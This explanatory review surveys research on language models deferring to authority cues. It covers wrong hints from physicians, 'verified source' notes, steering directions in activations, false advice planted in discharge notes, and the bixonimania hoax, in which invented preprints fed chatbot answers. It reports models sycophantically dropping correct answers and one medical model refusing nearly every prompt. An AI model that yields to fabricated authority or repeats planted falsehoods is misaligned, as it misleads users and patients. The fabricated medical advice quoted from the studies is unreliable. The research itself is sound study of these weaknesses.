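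These numbers have two weaknesses. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the model's output probabilities, without letting the reasoning models write out any reasoning first, so their finding that reasoning models are about as susceptible as ordinary ones doesn't apply to how people use them. Several models also scored near chance without a hint. On the algebra problems, which have five options, the 11 models scored between 18.1 and 36.2 percent, and guessing would score 20 percent. A model that is guessing isn't abandoning an answer when it follows a professor's hint, and following the hint is reasonable.

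Qwen-2.5-14B scored 52.3 percent on MedQA without a hint and 70.4 percent when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. A wrong hint can help only by ruling out an option, so the score without a hint probably understates what the model could do. The gain still shrank as the endorser's rank rose, from 18.1 points with a first-year student to 15.2 with a third-year student and 9.4 with a resident. With a physician, the model scored 6.3 points lower than it did without a hint.

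Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) followed up in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* by testing three small models only on MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint. When a physician endorsed a wrong option, accuracy fell to 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent for Qwen3-8B and 34 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

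This time the researchers also let the models reason step by step, but this did not reliably restore the right answer. In one case, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's answer, in which bicarbonate was high. In another, Qwen3-8B attributed the caramel-like smell of one metabolic disease to a different one, which made the physician's answer fit. Joswin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how often reasoning helped.

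### The "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) put the note "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X is wrong, before trivia questions that listed two possible answers. They asked eight models to reply in a short sentence. In seven of them, the note flipped 45 to 88 percent of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

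A model guessing between two options is right half the time. If every mistake a model made without the note was a guess, about as many of its correct answers should have been guesses too. The last column below uses this assumption to estimate the share of correct answers that were lucky guesses. The true share is probably lower, because some mistakes will have been firm misconceptions.

| Model | Wrong without the note (%) | Correct answers flipped by the note (%) | Correct answers that may have been luck (%) |
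|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4 | 87.5 | 10 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 | up to 100 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 44.7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3 |

Luck could explain three-quarters of the flips in Qwen3.5 and all of them in OLMo-3.1, which scored below chance without the note. It could explain at most a fifth of the flips in GPT-5.4, Gemma-4 and Grok-4.20. Gemini's result is based on the 77 percent of its replies that the scoring program could parse.

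The size of the effect also depends on the setup. Qwen3.5 gave the endorsed wrong answer to 50 percent of the questions in this comparison and to 85 percent in a later one with fewer questions. Moving the endorsement into a block presented as a retrieved document cut the later figure to 41 percent.

To see whether the effect grows with authority, Kumar and Chopra compared four conditions:

1. no note
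2. "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y"
3. "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y"
4. "According to the verified source, it is X"

In all five open-weight models, the hedged wording flipped the fewest answers and the verified source the most. But the wordings differ in more than authority. The second contains "suggests" and "might", the third names no source, and the fourth drops both the hedging and the mention of the correct answer, Y. A plain statement may be more persuasive than a hedged one, whoever makes it. In a separate check of Gemma-4, the word "verified" also seemed to matter. The model's wrong-answer rate was about 13 percent with hedged wording and 21 percent with assertive wording, but 66 percent with a weak mention of a verified source and 67 percent with a more authoritative one.

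### When the user claims to be the expert

Sycophancy is when a model goes along with a user's opinion at the expense of accuracy. To test whether deferring to a source is the same thing, Kumar and Chopra had the user claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer the source endorsed. On 1,024 questions, the verified source raised GPT-5.4's wrong-answer rate by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the source added 79.6 points and the user's claim 0.8. Developers increasingly train models not to give in to users, which may explain the gap. The gap was also wide in GPT-OSS and Gemma-4, but in Qwen3.5 the user's claim had 85 percent of the source's effect, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

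The hedge "pretty sure" may have weakened the user's claim. The user's line also came after the question and the source's note before it, but that order should have favoured the user. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models deferred more to an authority's wrong claim when it came after the question, by up to 9.9 points.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions in which the user endorsed one wrong option and an apparently credible source endorsed another. When the models changed their answer, they chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

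Other studies find that stated expertise makes hardly any difference. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user's opinion swayed models whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced, and the rate of sycophancy changed by no more than 4.4 percent. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions and varied how the user presented an answer. The models' accuracy differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 whether users called themselves experts in the area, experts in another area or non-experts.

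Joswin and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues. The earlier study described general competence, such as the ability to work independently, instead of naming a recognised position. It also paired expertise with questions at random, so a novice in statistics might comment on quantum computing. Finally, its users described their own expertise, while the physician in the medical tests was someone other than the user.

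The results of Seo and colleagues support the third explanation. Users who claimed to be experts in the right field gained no extra influence, but the sentence "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 0.16 when X was wrong. This difference is hard to justify by how easily the claims can be checked, since the user types both. People may exaggerate their own expertise more readily than they invent someone else's, but the models cannot check either claim.

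Confidence also mattered in this study, and users who said they were not very sure had the least influence. This makes the hedging in Kumar and Chopra's wordings a problem. The most effective framing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy by 0.29. The literally correct reply to that question is X, so the result may have little to do with deference. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may change the task.

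A model can thus respond strongly to a user's opinion and hardly at all to the user's credentials. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim moved their models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a claim from a credible source moved them much more than either. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have measured the effects of source and wording together, so comparisons between studies remain rough.

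### Finding a direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation direction is a pattern in those numbers that researchers can add or remove to test what it controls. Kumar and Chopra computed a direction for authority in each of their five open-weight models.

They ran the same questions in three versions: with no note (N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (C) and with the source endorsing the wrong one (W). For each version they averaged the activations at one layer and one position in the text, which gave three averages, μN, μC and μW. Subtracting μN from each of the others shows how an endorsement shifts the activation. They added the two shifts together and scaled the result to a length of 1:

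v = [(μC − μN) + (μW − μN)] / ‖(μC − μN) + (μW − μN)‖

Averaging over hundreds of questions largely cancels out their individual differences, and including correct endorsements keeps the direction from simply representing a wrong answer. However, both shifts compare a note with no note, so the direction reflects the presence of an endorsement as well as its authority.

The first test was to add a multiple of v to the activations while the model answered a question without any note. At the best setting for each model, this flipped 58.8 percent of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 32.7 percent in GPT-OSS, 19.0 percent in OLMo-2 and 16.1 percent in Qwen3.5. Random directions of the same length changed the rate by only 1 or 2 points. The direction affects the answer, but the effect may not be deference, because the prompt contains no endorsement to defer to.

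Removing a direction is a better test, since the endorsement stays in the prompt. The formula is:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h is the activation, and h · v measures how far it extends along v. The number α sets how much of the part along v to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. For example, if h were (3, 4), v were (1, 0) and α were 1, then h · v would be 3 and h′ would be (0, 4), with the part along v removed and the rest unchanged.

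To separate sources from users, Kumar and Chopra computed one direction from wrong notes by the verified source and another from wrong claims by the user. They then removed each from both kinds of prompt. The table shows the change in how often the model gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model and direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|
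| Qwen3.5, source direction | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5, user direction | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS, source direction | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS, user direction | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1, source direction | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1, user direction | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In these three models, removing the source direction cut deference to the source by roughly 65 to 80 points and had much less effect on deference to the user. The separation is weakest in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. As a control, the researchers removed a direction for the model's usual assistant persona, which changed almost nothing in any of the three.

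The source and user directions are nearly the same, so their different effects are surprising. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder depends on who it was. Removing the source direction would then disrupt the part specific to sources but leave enough of the user's part to have an effect. They call this an interpretation because they did not isolate the two parts. In GPT-OSS, the angle between the directions is only about 6 degrees, so removing the user direction from a shift along the source direction would leave just a tenth of the shift. Yet the model still followed the source nearly as often as before.

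A second experiment gives firmer support. Kumar and Chopra used prompts that attributed the same claim to either a verified expert source or the user. They computed the difference between the two in the model's activations, removed what both had in common, and added the rest to the activations for new prompts. Shifting source prompts towards the user lowered deference by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1, which closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap between source and user. Shifting user prompts the other way raised deference by similar amounts, and the effect held with two other wordings.

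The method failed in the remaining two models. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to the source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction (65.9), so the experiment does not separate the effect of deference from that of the assistant persona. Gemma-4 followed the verified source readily, but its authority direction had little effect on this. Adding the direction flipped 10.6 percent of answers in one run and 1.7 percent in a repeat run. Removing it reduced wrong answers on trivia only from 58.7 to 55.8 percent. The direction seems to track whether the prompt contains an endorsement without determining whether Gemma-4 follows it.

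### From expert prose to job titles

Mammen and colleagues built their direction from writing style alone. They took 100 questions from science, medicine and law and prepared four factually correct answers to each, one in the style of each of the four ranks. None of the answers named its author's rank. An expert-style answer defines *mens rea* as the mental state "necessary to establish liability for a specific offense", while the novice version begins "It's basically just a fancy way of saying". The direction is the average difference between the activations for the highest-rank and lowest-rank answers.

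The researchers then subtracted the direction for expert-sounding prose while the models answered multiple-choice questions with a wrong hint. Each hint contained only a job title and an answer option, with no expert prose. Subtracting the direction still made the models follow wrong hints from experts less often, and adding it made hints from low-ranking people more persuasive. If this holds up, sounding like an expert and being called one affect a model partly through the same internal pattern. An anonymous text in a clinical style could then gain some of the influence of a physician's title.

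The evidence for this is thin. Mammen and colleagues report that every model they steered improved "to varying degrees", but they show the improvement only in a chart for physicians' hints on one medical dataset and give no numbers. The expert and novice answers also differ in content as well as register. In an example about gene editing, the expert answer mentions double-stranded breaks in DNA, while the novice answer compares the process to find-and-replace in a document. The direction may therefore partly represent precision or detail.

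A later result by two of the same researchers fits poorly with this. For each question, Joswin and colleagues computed the difference between the activations with and without a physician's hint. Adding that difference to the same question without the hint reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the flips. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no better than a random direction. This is partly to be expected, because the hints endorsed different letters and an average cannot point to any one of them. But they also averaged the difference in activations between a physician's hint and a first-year student's, and added it to prompts that already contained a lower-ranking person's hint. That had a negligible effect too, even though these prompts supplied the letter.

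Joswin and colleagues conclude that no general "trust more" direction exists in their three models. This result and that of Mammen and colleagues can both be right, because Joswin's team computed its direction from hints and added it, while Mammen's team computed its direction from prose and mainly subtracted it. Neither team has tested the other's direction on the same models and questions, which would settle whether the results conflict.

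They also argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from inside the model. A small classifier trained to read the correct letter from the activations was right more than 90 percent of the time in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-9B, but only about 5 percent of the time in later layers on questions where the hint flipped the model's answer, compared with 25 percent by chance. The classifier was trained on prompts without hints, where the correct letter is usually the one the model is about to give. It may therefore have learned to read the model's next answer, in which case the knowledge could still be present in another form.

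### Whether deferring is a mistake

A model told that a verified source gives an answer has received testimony, and Shapira and colleagues defend some deference to testimony. In their view, a model that adopts a user's false belief usefully revises its answer in light of new information but gives the user's word too much weight.

Their experiments show that the models treat claims partly as evidence. The same wrong answer persuaded them more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. They also agreed with a mistaken user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the reply, so seeking the user's approval does not fully explain the agreement. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to stated accuracy in Claude and Gemma models. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when the opposing source was said to be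 right 20 percent of the time, but gave it up when the figure was 90 percent. On a calculus problem, by contrast, Qwen3-32B followed the wrong option whether the source's stated accuracy was 20, 50 or 90 percent, and also when the prompt presented the option as a student's guess.

Counting only the answers flipped by wrong hints overstates the harm of deference. Phi-4-Reasoning lost 37.9 points on MedQA when a physician's hint was wrong, but gained 28.6 when it was right. On these figures, following the hints raises accuracy overall if they are right more than 57 percent of the time, a rate physicians hopefully exceed.

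Whether a flip is justified depends on how sure the model was. With two possible answers, it should switch only if the source is more likely to be right than the model is. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time says Saturn. The odds for Uranus fall from 19:1 to about 2:1, or 68 percent, so the model should keep its answer.

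Kumar and Chopra's note includes no accuracy figure for its source. A source that was wrong once in a thousand cases would justify most of the changed answers. But the note doesn't identify the source or who verified it, and anyone can type the word "verified". After seeing the note, Qwen3.5 changed the third colour of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and OLMo-3.1 changed the number of human ribs from 24 to 22. These changes would be reasonable only if the anonymous note were more reliable than the model's knowledge of very familiar facts. The same applies to Grok-4.20, which answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly without the note and abandoned seven in eight of those answers with it. Asking for one short sentence left the models little room to mention a disagreement, but they could still have given the right answer.

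Claude Sonnet 5's deference to credible sources is also hard to defend. Shapira and colleagues tested it on a balanced set of questions. For half, the model had answered correctly and the source endorsed a wrong answer. For the other half, the model had answered incorrectly and the source endorsed the right answer. It adopted a credible source's answer 98 percent of the time, so even if it accepted every correction, it must have abandoned at least 96 percent of its correct answers. A model that weighed the source against its own knowledge would keep more of the answers it was sure of.

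Claude Opus 5 adopted the credible source's answer in only 27 percent of cases and the user's in 21 percent, while Sonnet 5 adopted the user's in 78 percent. Opus 5 was therefore much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many corrections. System prompts that warned models only against deferring to the user also reduced their use of credible sources. Across the four models, the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

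Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small open models. Out of several billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then followed users' wrong claims less often, but also accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so sycophancy and deference to credible sources depend on some of the same weights, but far from all.

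This is compatible with Kumar and Chopra's finding that source and user directions have different effects. Adding their authority direction, which they computed without any user claims, also made two models give in more often to a user who kept repeating a false premise. The share of conversations in which GPT-OSS gave in rose from 39 to 91 percent. Removing the direction reduced Qwen3.5's wrong answers to trivia questions with the verified-source note from 42.7 to 5.2 percent, with no detectable loss on two tests of general ability. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still learn from a correct source.

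## False medical claims in hospital notes and invented papers

A hospital discharge note describes a patient's treatment and what the patient should do after going home. Such notes combine several authority cues, including clinical language and the hospital's backing. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice false advice in these notes. The models missed false advice about five times as often in discharge notes as in posts from online forums. Press reports mostly attribute this difference to the clinical language, but the notes and the posts contained different claims, so the language may explain little of it.

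### Twenty models and three kinds of text

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* used three collections of false claims. For the first, two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. For the second, physicians picked 140 examples of common health rumours from more than 760 posts on two public forums. The third was a set of 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and checked.

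The models received each text with a neutral prompt to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, and with ten other prompts, each built around a logical fallacy such as an appeal to authority, popularity or emotion.

Reports differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives more than a million prompts and nine models. A summary from the *Lancet*, reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. The larger prompt count fits the study's design. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports 158,000 neutral prompts, and adding ten fallacy versions of each makes 1.74 million. The models were asked two questions about each prompt, whether it contained misinformation and whether it contained a fallacy, which brings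 the total to about 3.48 million. The press office may have counted the prompts before this doubling, but that wouldn't explain why it gives only nine models.

With the neutral prompt, the models accepted 50,108 false claims, or 31.7 percent. The three kinds of text gave very different results:

| Text | False claims | Accepted with the neutral prompt | Effect of adding an appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
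| Discharge notes | One fabricated recommendation per note | 46.1% | More accepted |
| Forum posts | 140 common health rumours | 8.9% | No material change |
| Vignettes | 300 invented cases | Low | More accepted |

The overall figure of 31.7 percent therefore depends on the mix of texts. If the models accepted claims in the vignettes about as often as in the forum posts, discharge notes must have made up about 60 percent of the prompts. With equal numbers of all three types of text, the average would have been about 21 percent.

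The models also differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false claims, and Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, accepted 63.6 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 percent on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25 percent. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. The medical model MediPhi appeared to accept no false claims, but Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that this was only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. The score counts only the false claims a model accepts, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4o was also almost two years old when the study came out, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models hospitals could buy today.

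### A senior clinician's endorsement

The study's comparison between prompts separates form from content better than its other comparisons, because the text and its false claim stay the same. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, reports that acceptance rose only from 32 to 35 percent when the prompt appealed to authority by describing a senior clinician's endorsement. A "slippery slope" prompt, which warned of serious consequences if the patient ignored the advice, raised it to 34 percent. The other eight fallacies lowered acceptance or made no significant difference.

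A rise of about three points is much smaller than both the 37-point gap between discharge notes and forum posts and the effect of a physician's endorsement on exam answers in small models. The prompt here asked the model to check a claim, which may have made it more skeptical.

Even the three points may not reflect deference. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the model considers it correct. A model that tends to answer yes would reject a false claim in the first case and accept it in the second, regardless of who had endorsed it. The researchers reworded each fallacy prompt several times, but that would remove this problem only if some versions asked whether the claim was correct and others asked whether it was incorrect.

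It is also unclear whether the prompts presented the clinician as the user or as someone else. Science-Based Medicine quotes a prompt about a third person with over 20 years of experience, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes the user as claiming to be the senior clinician. Seo and colleagues found that users swayed models far more by quoting an expert than by claiming expertise themselves, so averaging over both kinds of prompt could hide a larger effect from one of them.

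The appeal to popularity had a much bigger effect in the opposite direction. Acceptance fell by 19.8 points to 11.9 percent when the prompt included a statement that many people supported the claim. This could be a sensible response to evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, since people seldom defend sound medical advice by its popularity. Or the models may have recognised a common fallacy and taken it as a sign that the claim was false. To tell whether their judgement improved, one would need to know how often the same statement made them reject good advice.

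Text can influence a medical answer even when its source is not trustworthy. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. This shift was larger than the one produced by the clinician's endorsement, although models may be easier to influence when choosing between treatments than when judging a claim that is simply false.

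### Whether clinical language did the work

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) cites the study as systematic evidence of "clinical language shielding", in which medical wording protects a false claim from scrutiny. The notes and the forum posts each had their own false claims, although Science-Based Medicine says that both contained the same ones.

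The two sets of claims differ considerably. The discharge notes advised patients to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The forum rumours included rectal garlic and the idea that certain foods can replace prescription blood thinners. Doctors and fact-checkers rebut common rumours, and a model may have seen many of these rebuttals in training. No one had rebutted the advice in the discharge notes, because two physicians had just made it up. Some of this advice is also less outlandish than the rumours, and Luo and colleagues found that models object less often to plausible falsehoods.

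Physicians also wrote the vignettes, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them. If clinical wording were enough to make a model accept a false claim, the acceptance rate for vignettes should have been closer to the rate for discharge notes. The errors in the vignettes may have been more obvious, but then the difference is due to the content of the claims. A discharge note also contains genuine recommendations, so the model has to pick out the false one, while a forum post may contain little besides the rumour.

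A model can repeat a false claim without accepting it. Mount Sinai describes the models as repeating false claims and passing on lies, but if a doctor asks for a summary of a note, a model that writes "the patient was advised to drink cold milk" is reporting the note accurately. Adding a warning would be more helpful, but leaving one out doesn't mean that the model believes the advice. This objection doesn't excuse the models in the experiment, because their prompt asked them to look for errors. But the 46.1 percent doesn't measure the share of errors that would remain in a summary. A missed error can still cause serious harm. Girish Nadkarni, another leader of the study, told HCPLive that a patient who treats internal bleeding with cold milk instead of going to an emergency department could die.

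Other research suggests that register may have some effect. *MedFact* (2025), a fact-checking test based on Chinese medical texts, found that models were better at detecting the presence of an error in fabricated misinformation than in encyclopedia entries. The difference shrank when the models had to point to the wrong passage. A model can infer from a sensational tone that something is probably wrong without being able to identify the error. The models in the *Lancet Digital Health* study only had to report whether a text contained misinformation, so general suspicion of forum posts may explain some of their success with them.

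*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) comes closer to keeping the content fixed. A Google model retold 1,000 cases from medical exam questions in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one preoccupied with money and work and the other with family and tradition. Models answered the questions less accurately when the patients told the story. The study tested diagnosis and treatment, not the detection of false claims, but it makes the forum result more puzzling, because if everyday language makes models worse at medicine, they should have missed more errors in the forum posts. The retellings aren't exact equivalents, since the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy.

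*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, in a later study by the Mount Sinai researchers, brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices by 20 models from 16.6 to 10.1 percent. A direct test of register would present the same false recommendation as a discharge note, a leaflet and a forum post of equal length. It would do the same with a true recommendation, to distinguish a model that checks forum posts from one that rejects them all.

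### Why a model might reasonably trust a discharge note

If such a test did find an effect of clinical register, some of it would be justified, because advice in a hospital's records is right far more often than advice on a forum. Suppose that one in 100 recommendations in discharge notes is wrong, compared with half of the health claims on a forum, and that a model flags 60 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones as odd. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the claim being false.

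In a discharge note, the odds that a strange recommendation is false are 1/99 × 6, a probability of about 6 percent. In a forum post, the odds are 1 × 6, a probability of about 86 percent. A model that has to answer yes or no should therefore accept the strange claim in the note and reject an equally strange one in the forum post. In the experiment, this policy would look like gullibility because every note contained a false recommendation, and the models had no information indicating this.

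A hospital that uses a model to check its notes needs a different policy. A pharmacist needs only a minute to check a recommendation that turns out to be fine, but a missed error could kill someone, so a 6 percent chance of error is worth flagging. The study allowed only yes-or-no answers, so a model could not say "probably fine, but please check".

Clinical language also stops being a useful sign of credibility outside hospital records. A note in a records system comes from someone with access to that system, but anyone can write like a doctor or medical researcher on the open web. In 2024, a Swedish team deliberately did so.

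### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania to see whether false information about it would appear in chatbots' answers. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts on Medium, the first in March 2024. Two papers, dated 26 April and 6 May, followed on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

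The team made the fraud easy to spot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, had a name that translates as "lying loser" and worked at a university that does not exist. At least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. The papers also thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and named the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" among their funders. Even the disease's name was a clue for doctors, since only psychiatry uses the ending "-mania".

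Chatbots repeated the invention anyway. According to a report in *Nature* cited by Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that did not.

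People also believed the preprints. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited them in an article on dark skin around the eyes. The article appeared in *Cureus*, which gave the fake disease a real mention in a peer-reviewed journal until *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. Anyone who had read the preprints through would have noticed Starfleet Academy, so the researchers probably relied on a title or an abstract.

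### Search, training or the question itself

A chatbot that talks about bixonimania could have learned the word in training, found it through a web search, or accepted it from the user's question.

The last route requires no planted pages. In 2025, Omar and colleagues put invented diseases, test results and clinical signs into 300 cases and gave them to six models. Without a warning in the prompt, the models elaborated on the inventions in up to 83 percent of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A chatbot asked "What is bixonimania?" may elaborate on the invented name in the same way. Copilot's remark that the condition is rare and intriguing could have come from the name alone. Gemini's answer is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the word suggests blue light, although the user's question may have mentioned it. When a chatbot names the disease in reply to a list of symptoms,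 the name must have come from the planted pages.

The chatbots' answers in April 2024 probably did not come from training, because developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it, and the first blog post was only weeks old. A web search could have found the posts straight away. The first preprint did not appear until the last few days of April, so any earlier answers could only have drawn on the blog posts, which limits what the case shows about academic format.

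Later answers could have come from either web search or training data. Smithsonian magazine writes that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025 to someone describing the symptoms, and by then the pages could have entered the training data of newer models. They would first have had to pass developers' filters for web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate whether pages do. The simplest way to tell the two sources apart is to ask about the symptoms with web search switched off. If the model still names the disease, it learned the name in training. A model whose training data ended before March 2024 would serve as a control.

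After *Nature* published its report in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers, but they may not have become better at spotting fabricated research. A search for bixonimania now finds news articles about the hoax, and the preprint server has removed both papers, so even a chatbot that repeats whatever it finds would get the answer right. A fairer retest would use a new invented disease that no journalist has written about.

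Omar told *Nature* that models make more such errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor had written it. The bixonimania hoax is weak evidence for this because it had no comparison group. Every page that mentioned the word came from the hoax, so a search could return nothing else, and Wan and colleagues found that a passage's relevance to the question matters more than scholarly style. The chatbots also may never have received the jokes, because search tools often give a model only the passages that best match the question, and an acknowledgement to Starfleet Academy doesn't match a question about itchy eyes. To measure the effect of the academic format, the team would have needed to invent a second disease with the same symptoms and cause and describe it only in casual blog posts.

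## Training documents that look reliable

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Nobody labels this text as true or false, but a model predicts better if it infers what kind of author wrote it. For example, a page that calls vaccines poison is more likely to go on to make other claims that doctors reject than a page that reads like a medical textbook. Register is one clue to the kind of author, so even before developers train models on anybody's preferences, the models could come to treat the look of a text as evidence of what it will claim.

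Such a habit could affect how a model uses a text in its prompt, which the experiments on web pages, hints and discharge notes measured. It could also affect how much a model learns from a text during training.

### Reliable and unreliable authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors who are usually right into a "truthful persona", based on features their texts share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model with such a persona should be able to generalize truthfulness from one topic to another.

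In one experiment, researchers trained Alpaca, an early open chat model, on truthful answers to four-fifths of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Alpaca then answered 74.4 percent of the other 164 questions truthfully, up from 39.0 percent before training. Human graders judged fewer answers truthful, but their figure also rose, from 31.7 to 58.0 percent. The questions concern unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned the answers from the training examples. Training on two ordinary question sets did not raise the score.

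On a second collection of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. Also, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can gain points just by learning to answer "no".

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each equation began with its author's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others rarely did. The model then gave true answers for a reliable author even with an operator it had never seen that author use. In another version, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others, and the model showed no such consistent pattern.

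Whichever author an equation named, a simple classifier could recover the true answer from the model's activations at least 91 percent of the time, and another could recover the false answer at least 79 percent of the time. The author's name therefore seemed to affect which answer the model gave, but not whether it had computed the true one. The experiment identified authors only by name, so it shows that a model can group authors by reliability but not that it uses their writing style to do so.

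Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model gains from tracking reliability. Their artificial texts consist of two statements, such as France's capital followed by Churchill's nationality. In a share ρ of the texts both statements are true, and in the rest both are random. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first statement gives the correct ending of the second a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first statement knows whether to expect a correct ending. When there are many possible endings, this reduces its average prediction error by

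H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. The gain is 1 bit if half of the texts are true and only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Small models learned to exploit even the smaller gain. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches and began to separate true from false texts after about 7,500.

These texts contain no stylistic clues, so a model can learn to recognise an unreliable context from its content alone. The larger Llama-3-8B reacted to content in a similar way. It was 4.55 times less likely to complete the next sentence correctly after two false sentences about the languages people speak than after two true ones.

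It is less clear that false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 news articles and found that in 0.09 percent of pairs of events from the same article, both events were labelled "certain-false", about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels show whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike and a march were both called off would contain two "false" events, so the figure is weak evidence about unreliable authors.

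### Learning which tag to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a marker of reliability changes what a model learns from new text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with no preference training, mainly the 2.8-billion-parameter version. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the models in two stages.

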